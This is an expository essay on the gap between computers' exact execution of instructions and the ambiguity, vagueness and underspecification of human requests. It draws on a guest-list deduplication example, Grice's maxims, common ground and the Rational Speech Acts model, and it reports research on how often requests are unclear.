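# Communicating Goals to Machines: Exact Processing and the Ambiguity of Human Requests

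## What a computer does with an instruction

For most of the history of computing, people have told machines what to do by writing programs. A program is a sequence of instructions for performing a computation, written in a notation designed for the purpose. The machine follows the instructions as written, whether or not they say what the writer meant. When people ask one another for things, they say "tidy this up" or "book somewhere nice" and leave the listener to work out the rest. Programmers, linguists and the builders of AI systems have all worked on the difference between these two ways of asking.

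### Following a rule to the letter

The digital computer was modeled on a clerk who calculated by hand. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) describes this clerk as working from a book of fixed rules, with "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". The machine keeps its rules in part of its store instead of a book. One of Turing's sample instructions adds the number in storage position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and puts the result back in 4302. The machine holds this instruction as ten digits, 6809430217, and the last two, 17, specify the operation. The digits do not indicate whether the numbers are wages or rainfall, or why anyone wants the sum.

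A control unit takes instructions from the store in order, except where an instruction sends it to another position. Such jumps let a program repeat itself. Turing compares this to a notice in the hall that tells a boy, Tommy, to call at the cobbler's every morning until his mother's shoes are ready. Tommy would presumably stop if the shop burned down, but a program with the same loop would keep calling forever unless its writer had provided for that case.

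A computer moves between clearly separate states, and its current state and input together determine what it does next. If it starts again from the same state with the same input, it produces the same result. The exception, which Turing also describes, is a machine with a random element, such as an instruction to throw a die. Because the states are so distinct, the computer also retrieves symbols exactly as they were stored.

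Programmers rarely write strings of digits now. They use programming languages, which are formal languages, or notations whose rules fix which expressions are allowed and exactly what each one means. *How to Think Like a Computer Scientist*, an introductory textbook from Green Tea Press, illustrates such rules with arithmetic, where 3+3=6 obeys them and 3=+6$ does not. A single mistake of that sort, called a syntax error, prevents a Python program from running at all. A semantic error is harder to find because the program runs without an error message but does, in the textbook's words, "what you told it to do" instead of what its writer intended.

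Arithmetic suits such a machine because the notation contains everything needed to find the answer. The sum of 34957 and 70764 is 105721 no matter who asks or why. People find such sums harder. In one of Turing's specimen dialogues, a player takes thirty seconds over this one and gets it wrong by a hundred. The delay and the error are presumably deliberate, since Turing also remarks that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would at once give away a man pretending to be a machine.

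### The guest list

Everyday requests leave out much of what affects the answer. For example, a host might ask for help to "remove the duplicates from the guest list".

| Row | Name | Email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Maria Lopez | maria@a.example |
| 2 | Maria Lopez | m.lopez@b.example |
| 3 | Jon Smith | jon@c.example |
| 4 | John Smith | jon@c.example |
| 5 | Ana Ruiz | ana@d.example |
| 6 | Ana Ruiz | ana@d.example |

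A program needs a rule for "duplicate", and the simplest is that two rows are duplicates when they match in every character. The program starts at the top, compares each row with the ones above it and deletes the row if it matches any of them. Row 2 has the same name as row 1, but the addresses differ at the second character, so row 2 stays. Rows 3 and 4 share an address, but their names differ by an *h*, so row 4 stays too. Row 6 matches row 5 exactly, so the program deletes it and stops, with five rows left.

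The Python data library pandas has a function that works this way by default. Users can also set it to compare only some of the columns, keep the last copy instead of the first, or delete every copy, which would remove Ana Ruiz from the list. The function ignores pandas's own row labels when it compares rows, but if the host had typed 1 to 6 into an ordinary column, no two rows would match and all six would stay.

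The "Remove duplicates" command works differently in different spreadsheets. Excel compares what appears in the cell, so it treats 3/8/2006 and Mar 8, 2006 as different values even though they are the same date, according to Microsoft's *Filter for unique values or remove duplicate values*. Google Sheets treats cells that differ only in formatting or capitalization as duplicates, according to Google's *Split text, remove duplicates, or trim whitespace*. Both rules are exact, but neither company can know which one a given user has in mind. Because the command permanently deletes data, Microsoft advises users to look at the unique values and copy the data elsewhere first.

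The host may have wanted one entry per person or per address, or may have meant only the obvious double entry. The program contains no record of what the host wanted, so it can't determine whether five rows is the right answer. It would return the same five rows whether or not they were what the host wanted. In *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, the software designer Stephen Wolfram (2016) argues that the machine can execute, but "something or someone has to define what its goals should be".

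The host could write down the goal separately from the program. Software engineers would call this a specification, a statement of what a result must satisfy rather than the steps that produce it. For the exact-match rule, the specification might require that no two rows of the result are identical and that, apart from repeats, the result contains the same rows as the original. Many programs meet both requirements, some by comparing rows pair by pair and others by sorting the list first. Without the second requirement, a program that deletes the entire list would also meet the specification. The software engineer David Parnas, whom Kelly-Bootle quotes in an essay on the subject, held that specifications should give programmers exactly what they need, "no more and no less", which is hard to do. A computer can test a result against a specification as strictly as it carries out the steps, but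 someone still has to choose the specification, because the host's seven-word request doesn't determine it.

We can, in principle, measure how much a request leaves open. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the engineer Claude Shannon measured information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three bits, because each question halves the number left, from eight to four to two to one. In general, *N* equally likely possibilities come to log₂ *N* bits. A program that may keep or delete each of six rows has 2⁶ = 64 possible results, so someone who had no idea what the host wanted would face six bits of uncertainty. Anyone who has heard the request faces far less, since it makes a few of the 64 results likely and most of them absurd.

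Shannon was concerned with getting a message from one place to another intact, and he set its meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Computing also separates the accuracy of a message from its meaning. A machine can store the host's request for twenty years and return it without a single wrong bit, but the word "duplicates" will be no clearer than it was.

### People, programs and language models

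Teachers of computing have long summed this up by contrasting people with computers. *A BIG DIFFERENCE Between People and Computers*, a slide from a 2001 University of Washington course, states that people are very good at resolving ambiguity and taking context into account and computers are not, so anyone who instructs a computer must be precise. Slides from the university's course a few months earlier say that computers have no imagination or intuition, take everything literally and are "not purposeful".

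This account is mostly right for programs that somebody has written out rule by rule, but even there it was never complete. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1967) thought the "rigid rules" view useful for reassuring beginners. For advanced programs, he compared it to the claim that houses are nothing but arrangements of building materials, which is true but explains very little about houses. Programmers also wrote rules for guessing what a user meant. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls an old machine with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which tried to work out what she had intended by a faulty command and succeeded surprisingly often.

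The contrast no longer holds for language models. A language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and usually trained further to follow requests. Such a model needs no new kind of machine. Turing pointed out that one digital computer with enough storage can, speed aside, do the work of any other, given the right program. Companies run large models on chips built for fast parallel arithmetic, but those chips are digital computers too, and they carry out a model's additions and multiplications as strictly as any machine compares rows.

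Training, rather than a programmer, produces the rule that a language model uses to get from a request to a reply. It adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's predictions fit the text. Given the host's request and the six rows, the model can suggest that Jon and John Smith are probably the same man, though nobody wrote a rule about the letter *h*.

An ordinary file gives back exactly what went into it, while a model keeps only the numbers that training produced. Shannon's paper gives a small example. It imitates English using only the frequencies with which letters follow one another, and produces strings like CRATICT FROURE BIRS. Such a frequency table holds a good deal about English, but nobody could recover the original texts from it. A modern model's numbers hold far more, enough to reproduce some much-copied passages word for word, but accuracy isn't guaranteed, and a wrong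 quotation can be as fluent as a right one. Most systems also choose each next word partly by chance, so the same request can bring different replies.

Developers can combine the two kinds of software. An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a request. It could open the host's file, decide that the two Smiths are one person, and write and run a short pandas program to delete the extra row. The program would follow its instructions exactly, but the decision that the Smiths are one person would still be a guess. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that context from memory and tools is likely to improve a model's grasp of what people mean, though it acknowledges that data on this are missing.

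The claim about imagination and intuition has probably aged worst of those on the old slides. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, for about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he steered the search while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and he acknowledges that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages.

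The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics whose software checks every step. A program of the old, literal sort therefore tested an argument that a fallible system had proposed. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran the steps through several independent checkers. They also put the formal statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Without this second check, the 17 million lines could in principle have been a valid proof of the wrong statement.

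A recent case gives a reason for such care. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared an earlier OpenAI Lean proof, on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, with its accompanying paper and found that the two did not match. Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution.

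Alpöge does not yet understand all of his own proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute will wait at least two years, and for general acceptance by mathematicians, before awarding its million-dollar prize. Still, a result that has passed this many checkers is hard to doubt. It is unclear how far a model's mathematical ability carries over to tasks like making a guest list. Lean rejects each faulty step, so a model can make any number of mistakes on the way to a proof, but nobody has such a checker for a host's wishes. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

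Turing proposed testing machines through conversation. In his game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then decides which is which. He guessed that in about fifty years the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a version in Finnish. The researchers had predicted that judges would beat chance, since Finnish language and culture ought to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The sample is small, and judges who could spot the machine 60 per cent of the time would do this badly in roughly one such series out of five. *Who are you?* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which the results depended strongly on the model's prompt. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human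 in 73 per cent of games when its prompt gave it a persona.

A program can pass for a person in a chat without understanding much of what the other party wants. Teaching notes from the University of Birmingham compare two signs, "Dogs must be carried" and "Safety hats must be worn". They have the same form, but only the second requires you to have the item it names, and the notes claim that no computer program can tell the difference. That claim was reasonable for programs that followed hand-written rules. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight language models on irony, indirect requests and other meanings that speakers leave unstated. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged 97.5 per cent on English items written for the test and 86.4 per cent on items drawn from dialogue. When the models made mistakes in longer dialogue, they chose the literal reading more often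 than people did.

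## Ambiguous, vague and incomplete requests

When a host asks for help to remove the duplicates from a guest list, some results would satisfy the host and others would not. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, build their definition of a request on this. They start from the set *M* of all possible outputs. For the six-row guest list, these are the 64 ways of keeping or deleting rows. A constraint is a test that every output either passes or fails. Users state some constraints and leave others unstated, expecting the listener to respect them anyway. The task *T* corresponds to the set of outputs that pass every test:

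⟦*T*⟧ = {*y* ∈ *M* : *c*(*y*) = 1 for every constraint *c*, stated or unstated}

Here *c*(*y*) is 1 if output *y* passes test *c* and 0 if it fails. The host stated one constraint, that the list should have no duplicates. An unstated one is that everyone the host means to invite should still be on it. An empty list fails the second test.

A request is ambiguous if it has two or more meanings. "Find me a chair for Friday's meeting" could be about furniture or about someone to run the meeting, and no output satisfies both. A word is vague if, like "tall", it has borderline cases that its meaning does not settle. A request is underspecified if it leaves open choices that affect the result, even with the available context. "Book a table for dinner" has one meaning, but whoever books it still needs a time and a number of people.

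People often call vague and incomplete requests "ambiguous". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the sentence "Jane's sister will come to visit", which some people consider ambiguous when Jane has several sisters. "Sister" means the same thing in each case, though, and the listener just doesn't know which one is coming. Bach (1998), in *Ambiguity*, warns against confusing ambiguity with vagueness, unclarity and inexplicitness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, however, treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, because one vague expression corresponds to many more precise ones. We distinguish these problems here because they need different remedies. Asking someone which kind of chair they want usually settles the matter, but someone has to choose the height at which people count as tall, because no question will reveal it.

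Whether a request is underspecified also depends on the circumstances. "Send the report to Sam" is enough in an office with one Sam but not in an office with five. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about agents, defining a query as underspecified when it and its context do not uniquely determine the actions the user intended. Read strictly, this definition would cover almost every request, since few users intend one exact sequence of actions. Limiting it to choices that affect the result avoids this problem.

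### Eight readings of the guest list

The host's request doesn't specify which rows count as duplicates or whether to keep a copy of them. Two rows might count as duplicates if they match on the whole row, on the name, on the email address, or on either the name or the email address. The host might want to keep one row from each group of duplicates or remove the whole group. The table shows which rows remain, assuming the first copy is the one kept.

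| Rows match on | One copy kept | Every matching row dropped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole row | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (five rows) | 1, 2, 3, 4 (four rows) |
| Name | 1, 3, 4, 5 (four rows) | 3, 4 (two rows) |
| Email | 1, 2, 3, 5 (four rows) | 1, 2 (two rows) |
| Name or email | 1, 3, 5 (three rows) | None |

All eight lists are different, but some have the same length, so a host who checks only the number of rows could miss the difference. For example, matching on names leaves one Maria Lopez and both Smiths, while matching on addresses leaves two Marias and one Smith.

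Choosing among the eight readings would take three bits if they were equally likely, but they aren't. Most listeners would rule out the right-hand column from what they know about parties. Ana Ruiz shouldn't lose her invitation because somebody typed her name in twice. The words alone still allow that column, since an election official who wants to discard all the ballots of anyone who voted twice would also ask for duplicates to be removed.

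It's debatable which kind of gap each choice is. "Remove the duplicates" seems to have two meanings, one of which keeps one copy, so that choice looks like ambiguity. The choice of column looks more like underspecification, since "duplicate" means the same thing whether it applies to names or addresses. The eight readings also don't cover everything the host might want, such as combining Maria's two addresses in one row, which isn't among the 64 results.

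### Mistakes and contradictions

Some requests go wrong even though their meaning is clear. If the host opens last year's guest list by accident, a program can remove the duplicates correctly and the result will still be useless. In the terms above, the set of results that the words describe doesn't include the one the user wants.

A question based on a mistake can look like an incomplete request. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) discusses a quiz question that asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". These are two different pieces, the first by Felix Mendelssohn and the second by Richard Wagner. The official answer was Mendelssohn, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Wagner, and the software used in the study to find underspecified questions flagged this as one. The person who wrote the question had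 mistaken two pieces for one, rather than left out a detail, and would have to learn this before they could say which composer they meant.

Instructions can also conflict. Suppose the host asks for one row per email address and also asks to keep both Jon and John Smith. The Smiths share an address, so none of the 64 results satisfies both instructions, and the set of acceptable results is empty. This differs from the reading in the table that leaves no rows, which does produce a result, an empty guest list. Wagner and colleagues leave self-contradictory requests out of their framework, noting that these show up as failures when people try to carry them out. The same two instructions would be compatible if the Smiths had separate addresses, so a host who hasn't studied the list can't notice the conflict.

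### Heaps, vehicles and unforeseen cases

The oldest puzzle about vagueness concerns a heap of sand and is usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides, in the 4th century BC (*Sorites Paradox*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) starts with a million grains, which certainly make a heap. Because "heap" has no sharp boundary, removing one grain from a heap should leave a heap. Repeating that step 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The reasoning also works in reverse. One grain is not a heap, and adding one grain never makes the difference, so a million grains are not a heap.

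Philosophers have proposed several solutions. According to the epistemic theory, there is an exact number at which a heap begins, but we can't know it. Degree theories allow "this is a heap" to be partly true. Supervaluationists count a statement as true only if it is true for every reasonable place to draw the line. None of these theories gives a program a number to use, but a degree theory can be put into practice. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science models "tall" with a cutoff that is normally distributed, with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability that a man of height *x* counts as tall is the probability that the cutoff lies below *x*, which is 16 per cent at 175 cm, 50 per cent at 180 cm and 84 per cent at 185 cm.

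But a guest is either on the list or not. If the host wants to catch misspelled names, the program needs a rule for how similar two names must be. A rule that allows a difference of one letter would match Jon Smith with John Smith, but also with Joan Smith, who may be his wife. Defining a request as a set of outputs runs into the same difficulty, because each test has to return 1 or 0 and a vague word doesn't always determine which.

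In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a similar problem, using a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart distinguished a core of clear cases from a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, where a judge can't deduce the answer from the word and has to decide what the rule should cover. Ordinary speakers can't settle such cases either. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and the same person may answer differently on different occasions.

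Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with an example from the core. Some local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but it's doubtful that the rule was meant to keep it out. A more exact definition of "vehicle" wouldn't help, because the answer depends on the rule's purpose, which its wording doesn't state.

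The city could write a longer rule that lists bicycles, skates and toy cars, but the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that such rules can never be complete. According to Shapiro and Roberts's *Open Texture and Analyticity*, he introduced the term "open texture" in a 1945 symposium on verifiability. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarizes his argument that no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because we can't foresee them all. Waismann imagined a creature that looked like a cat and then grew to a gigantic size, or came back from the dead. Our definition of "cat" wouldn't settle whether to call it one, because nobody had thought to include a clause for such cases.

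Waismann described open texture as the possibility of vagueness. He thought more accurate rules could remove the vagueness we have noticed, but not the vagueness that some future case may reveal. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes this description and objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries. The second objection matters less to a programmer, because conventional programs usually rely only on definitions.

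Suppose the host has decided that guests with the same name or the same email are duplicates, and a seventh reply arrives from a Maria Lopez at jon@c.example. Her name matches rows 1 and 2, and her address matches rows 3 and 4. A program that deletes any row matching an earlier one would leave rows 1, 3 and 5. A program that treats every chain of matching rows as one guest would leave only rows 1 and 5, removing Jon Smith because a Maria had used his address. The host's definition doesn't settle which result is right, because the question didn't come up with the first six rows.

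### The ladder of specification

People can reasonably leave things out of a request. Wagner and colleagues arrange requests on what they call a ladder of specification, by how people's words relate to what they mean.

Overspecification is at one end, where the speaker gives more information than necessary, as in "a cat, not a dog". This makes the request longer but can prevent a misunderstanding. Full specification is next and states every relevant detail, as program code or the exact numerical values of a color do. It can leave out irrelevant details. For example, the instruction x=1+2 fixes the value that the computer stores but not where in memory it goes, which almost nobody needs to know.

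The next level is pragmatic underspecification, where speakers want more than they say and expect listeners to infer the rest. It takes three forms. Speakers with a clear intention have a particular result in mind and rely on shared knowledge, as when a client asks for "professional styling". Speakers with latent preferences discover them only when they see a result. Speakers who delegate leave some details to the listener's judgment. The last level is indifference, where the speaker really would accept any of the options.

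Listeners make mistakes when they confuse indifference with an unspoken preference. Two listeners can respond differently to an indifferent speaker and both be right, but a result that ignores an unspoken preference is a failure even if it obeys every word of the request. It can be hard to tell which applies. Wagner and colleagues give "use any reasonable color scheme" as an example of indifference, but yellow text on a white background wouldn't be reasonable, so the speaker is indifferent only within limits that the listener has to work out.

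This also explains why people don't specify everything. Leaving out a detail does no harm if the listener can infer it or the speaker doesn't care about it, but Wagner and colleagues also prove that plain words lose this advantage once a task requires enough detail.

Their example of delegation is a manager who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment", which means putting a new version of some software into service. Delegation seems the right description of the request as a whole, but its details belong on different rungs. The manager clearly intends the engineer to update the software that customers use, not the test copy. She may have delegated the order of the steps and be indifferent to the name of the backup folder. She may also realize that she objects to Friday evening releases only after one goes wrong when everybody has left for the weekend. The ladder works better for sorting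 the open choices within a request than for sorting whole requests.

Delegation is also hard to express as a set of acceptable outputs. Wagner and colleagues say that the manager adopts the engineer's judgment, though not every choice is acceptable. Suppose two engineers release the software on a Tuesday, one after checking that support staff will be available and the other out of habit. Only the first used the judgment the manager was relying on, but a test of the output alone would give the same result for both.

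The listener's freedom also differs between the two cases. Wagner and colleagues say the listener has strong autonomy when the speaker is indifferent, and weak autonomy when the speaker has delegated the choice, because the listener must then still act in the speaker's interest. The wording often doesn't settle which kind the listener has; "whatever you think is best", for example, can mean either.

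### Users who have not decided

Latent preferences raise a more basic question. If users don't yet know what they want, is there any goal to communicate?

Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and sorted the gaps in users' requests by what the systems' designs assume. A request is underexpressed when the user has a specific answer in mind but hasn't conveyed it. It is underconstrained when it leaves open a detail that any reasonable choice would satisfy. It is indeterminate when the user cares about the detail but has no answer yet, and will form one on seeing the alternatives. If asked whether to keep one row per person or one per address, the host might know at once, might not mind, or might think about it for the first time, perhaps remembering a couple who share an address.

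Even the third host has a goal, that everybody should get one invitation. The philosopher Michael Bratman, on whom Ram and colleagues draw, calls such intentions partial, because people commit to an end and fill in the details as they go. The host can communicate the goal, and a listener can understand it. But the host hasn't yet decided what to do about shared addresses, so even a perceptive listener couldn't infer the answer from the request. If someone asks, the host will have to make that decision.

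Wagner and colleagues write that users "discover" that they care about something, which suggests that the preference was already there. Ram and colleagues instead think that users form the missing condition during the interaction, so different options would have led them to want something else. If they are right, whoever chooses the options also helps to choose the goal. Ram and colleagues cite earlier work on "induced intents", in which users come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea.

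It's hard to tell which description is more accurate. Ram and colleagues coded the assumptions about users built into the systems, since a paper about a system doesn't show what its users were thinking. The formal model in Wagner and colleagues doesn't help either, because it starts with an output the user already has in mind. It therefore leaves out undecided users, although the ladder includes them. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that latent preferences lead to repeated attempts, but their analysis assumes a single attempt.

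Each description is probably true of some people, or of some details. Someone who has always hated orange may not think of it until they see an orange poster, while someone choosing between two shades of blue may have had no preference until they saw them.

### How common unclear requests are

The best-known attempt to count ambiguous questions is *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), which used 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and that had answers in Wikipedia. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. If they found several, they rewrote the question for each one, changing as little as possible, so that it had only that answer. Two workers did this independently for each of the 4,006 questions set aside for developing and testing models, and a third checked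 and combined their lists. A single worker annotated each of the other 10,036 questions.

In the first group, 51 per cent of the questions in the development set and 56 per cent in the test set had several answers. The share in the second group was 47 per cent, probably because a single worker missed more answers. Just under half of all 14,042 questions had several answers.

Many of the questions look clear. One person asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its cinema release on 16 November. Another asked how many sacks the football player Clay Matthews had in his career, but two players, a father and son, have that name. In a sample of 100 ambiguous questions, the most common problem, found in 39, was a reference that could mean more than one event. Only some of these questions are ambiguous in the narrow sense used here.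 The question about Clay Matthews has two distinct meanings, whereas someone who asks when the new season of *Family Guy* comes out has only left out the date.

The count also depends on how hard people look. Min and colleagues compared the lists that two workers made for the same question, using a score that reaches 100 when the lists are identical, and the score averaged only 60.8. After checking, agreement between the authors and the workers was 89.0 on a sample of 50 questions. Huang and colleagues mostly avoided the dataset because its workers had applied inconsistent standards and listing everything in Wikipedia draws finer distinctions than most people would. Someone who asks about the Harry Potter film probably wants the date it reached cinemas and would be surprised to hear that the question was unclear.

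Huang and colleagues used a small language model to classify questions from four widely used tests of question answering. It labeled 15.9 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA as underspecified and 53.4 per cent of those in FRAMES, with the other two in between. They define underspecification broadly, to include missing information ("what's the capital?"), words with several possible referents, unclear perspectives and unstated standards such as "best". The question in their title, "Who is the richest club in the championship?", leaves open at least the championship, the year and the measure of wealth.

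These percentages are rough. The classifier was right about 71 per cent of the time on 855 labeled questions, half of them underspecified, and 77 per cent of the time on a smaller set that an expert had checked. If it wrongly flagged 29 per cent of clear questions in every dataset, it would have flagged about 29 per cent of TriviaQA even if every question there were clear, but it flagged only 15.9 per cent. Its error rate must therefore vary between datasets, and nobody has measured it on these four. The ranking is more believable than the percentages, since TriviaQA consists of quiz questions written to have one answer.

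Conversations show what happens after an unclear request. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, and used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to label the users' messages. Users refined an earlier request or gave feedback on the reply in 26.5 per cent of messages, and repeated a request in another 4.8 per cent. Together, these made up about 43 per cent of user messages when opening messages are left out. After the fifth turn, refinements and feedback alone made up 83 per cent, though most conversations ended well before then.

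Not all of this is the fault of the request. The model may have misread a clear request or answered it badly, and the conversations date from when models were weaker. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collects messages in which students correct ChatGPT, such as "no i mean without using boolean". That message doesn't show whether the student had already mentioned the restriction.

*When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) provides some evidence for latent preferences in its data on a creative assistant. Of the people who used the assistant through chat, 44.4 per cent reformulated their requests, compared with 33.1 per cent of those who searched its gallery. Gallery users usually tried again because the results were irrelevant. Chat users had mostly seen an image and wanted to change it, with requests like "make it bluer". Some of them may have wanted blue from the start, but many probably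 thought about the color only when they saw the image. Wagner and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that users of the image generator Midjourney also write longer prompts as they go on, and interpret this as users spelling out what they had hoped the model would infer.

People may be leaving more unsaid in their prompts than they used to. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that didn't name the action rose from 37.1 to 52.0 per cent. This is partly because more of the 2025 prompts came from the middle of a conversation, where less needs to be spelled out, but the share also rose among opening prompts, from 32.4 to 44.6 per cent. The prompts all came from conversations that users had chosen to share. ChatGPT also had many more users by 2025,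 so the change may reflect different people rather than new habits.

A prompt can be clear without naming the action. Šekrst and Karlić give the example "to English", which a user in 2023 might have written as "translate this to English". On its own, the fragment doesn't identify the text or even the task, but hardly anyone would misunderstand it straight after a paragraph of French.

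## Context and background knowledge

Listeners usually fill gaps like the missing verb in "to English" without noticing. They do something similar with "Could you close the door?", which is literally a question about ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, the listener usually closes the door instead of answering "Yes".

### Working out what a speaker means

Most later accounts of how hearers work out what speakers mean start from the philosopher Grice, who lectured on the subject at Harvard in 1967. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) distinguishes what a speaker says from what the speaker implicates, Grice's word for what the hearer can work out beyond the words themselves. It treats conversation as a joint effort and proposes a cooperative principle, under which people should contribute whatever the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that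 point.

Grice sorts the maxims of cooperative conversation into four groups. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. Under Quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack good evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant, and under Manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly. Grice thought that similar expectations apply to other kinds of cooperation. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

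In one of Paul Grice's examples, a driver beside a stranded car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and she replies that there is a garage round the corner. She hasn't said that the garage is open, but her reply would be irrelevant if she thought it was closed or had no petrol to sell. The driver has no reason to think she is being unhelpful, so he can conclude that she thinks it is open, or at least that it may be.

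Speakers can also break a maxim so openly that the hearer looks for a reason. Suppose a teacher's reference for a philosophy job mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher knows the student and chose to write, so the reader can't explain the omission by assuming that the teacher had nothing more to say or didn't want to help. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the student is no good at philosophy and would rather not write it down.

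The same kind of reasoning explains why hardly anyone would remove both of Ana Ruiz's rows from the guest list. Host and helper both know that the list is for inviting people, so a host who wanted to remove everyone listed twice would know the helper didn't expect this and would have said so. The maxims don't help with the choice of column, though, because even a cooperative host could have meant either names or addresses.

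Grice lists what a hearer relies on to work out what a speaker implies: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the Cooperative Principle and its maxims, the context, other background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties have all this and know that they do. He also requires that the hearer be able to reach the implied meaning by argument, even if they grasped it intuitively. The argument needn't lead to a single conclusion. If someone remarks that a friend who works in a bank hasn't been to prison yet, the speaker may mean that the friend is easily tempted or that the friend's colleagues are treacherous. Grice accepts that when the list of possible explanations is open-ended, the implied meaning is indeterminate too.

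### Common ground

The last item on Grice's list is common ground, which is what speaker and listener both know and know that they share. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker introduced the technical notion in 1978, and the psychologist Herbert Clark made it central to his theory of language use. *Common Ground* (Clark, 1996) describes it as, in effect, the sum of two people's mutual knowledge, beliefs and suppositions.

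Two people can know the same thing without it being common ground. Suppose the host and the helper have each heard from a different cousin that John Smith is Jon's father. The host still can't rely on this when asking for help with the list, because as far as the host knows, the helper has never heard of John. Once one of them mentions it to the other, the host can leave it out of later requests.

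Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, compare conversation to a piano duet. The players have to agree on the piece, when to come in, and how loudly to play, and they can't begin to coordinate the content without "a vast amount of shared information".

Mutual knowledge is hard to define. If you and I mutually know that John is Jon's father, then I know it, you know it, I know that you know it, you know that I know that you know it, and so on without end. Nobody could hold an endless series of beliefs, and Clark remarks that this way of representing common ground, the best-known one, is psychologically impossible. Defining common ground by a shared basis avoids the series. If a host and a helper are looking at the same printed list on the same table, that situation gives each of them reason to think that both have seen row 4.

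People can also be wrong about what they share. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, point out that participants' assumptions about their common ground differ, though usually not too drastically. It is also difficult to show in an experiment that listeners use common ground at all. A listener who hands over the right cup when asked for "the red one" may be relying on the fact that both people can see it, or only on seeing it himself. Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, therefore proposes that experimenters keep the information constant and vary only whether it is common. Without that control, he argues, the results support a simpler theory.

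### The blue square and the blue circle

Grice's maxims don't yield numerical predictions, and he admitted finding relevance very difficult to analyze. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, replaced the maxims with a calculation, now called the Rational Speech Acts model. In this model, a listener imagines a speaker who is choosing words for a simpler listener, one who takes them literally.

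*Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework*, an online textbook chapter, works through the model with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants the listener to pick out one of them and can use only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The model has three formulas, for the literal listener L₀, the speaker S₁ and the pragmatic listener L₁:

L₀(*o* | *u*) ∝ ⟦*u*⟧(*o*) · P(*o*)

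S₁(*u* | *o*) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(*o* | *u*) − C(*u*)])

L₁(*o* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *o*) · P(*o*)

Here *o* is an object and *u* a word. ⟦*u*⟧(*o*) is 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 if it isn't, and P(*o*) is the probability, before the speaker says anything, that they mean that object. C(*u*) is the cost of the word, such as the effort of saying it, and α measures how reliably the speaker picks the most useful word. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we compute the right-hand side for every option and divide each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

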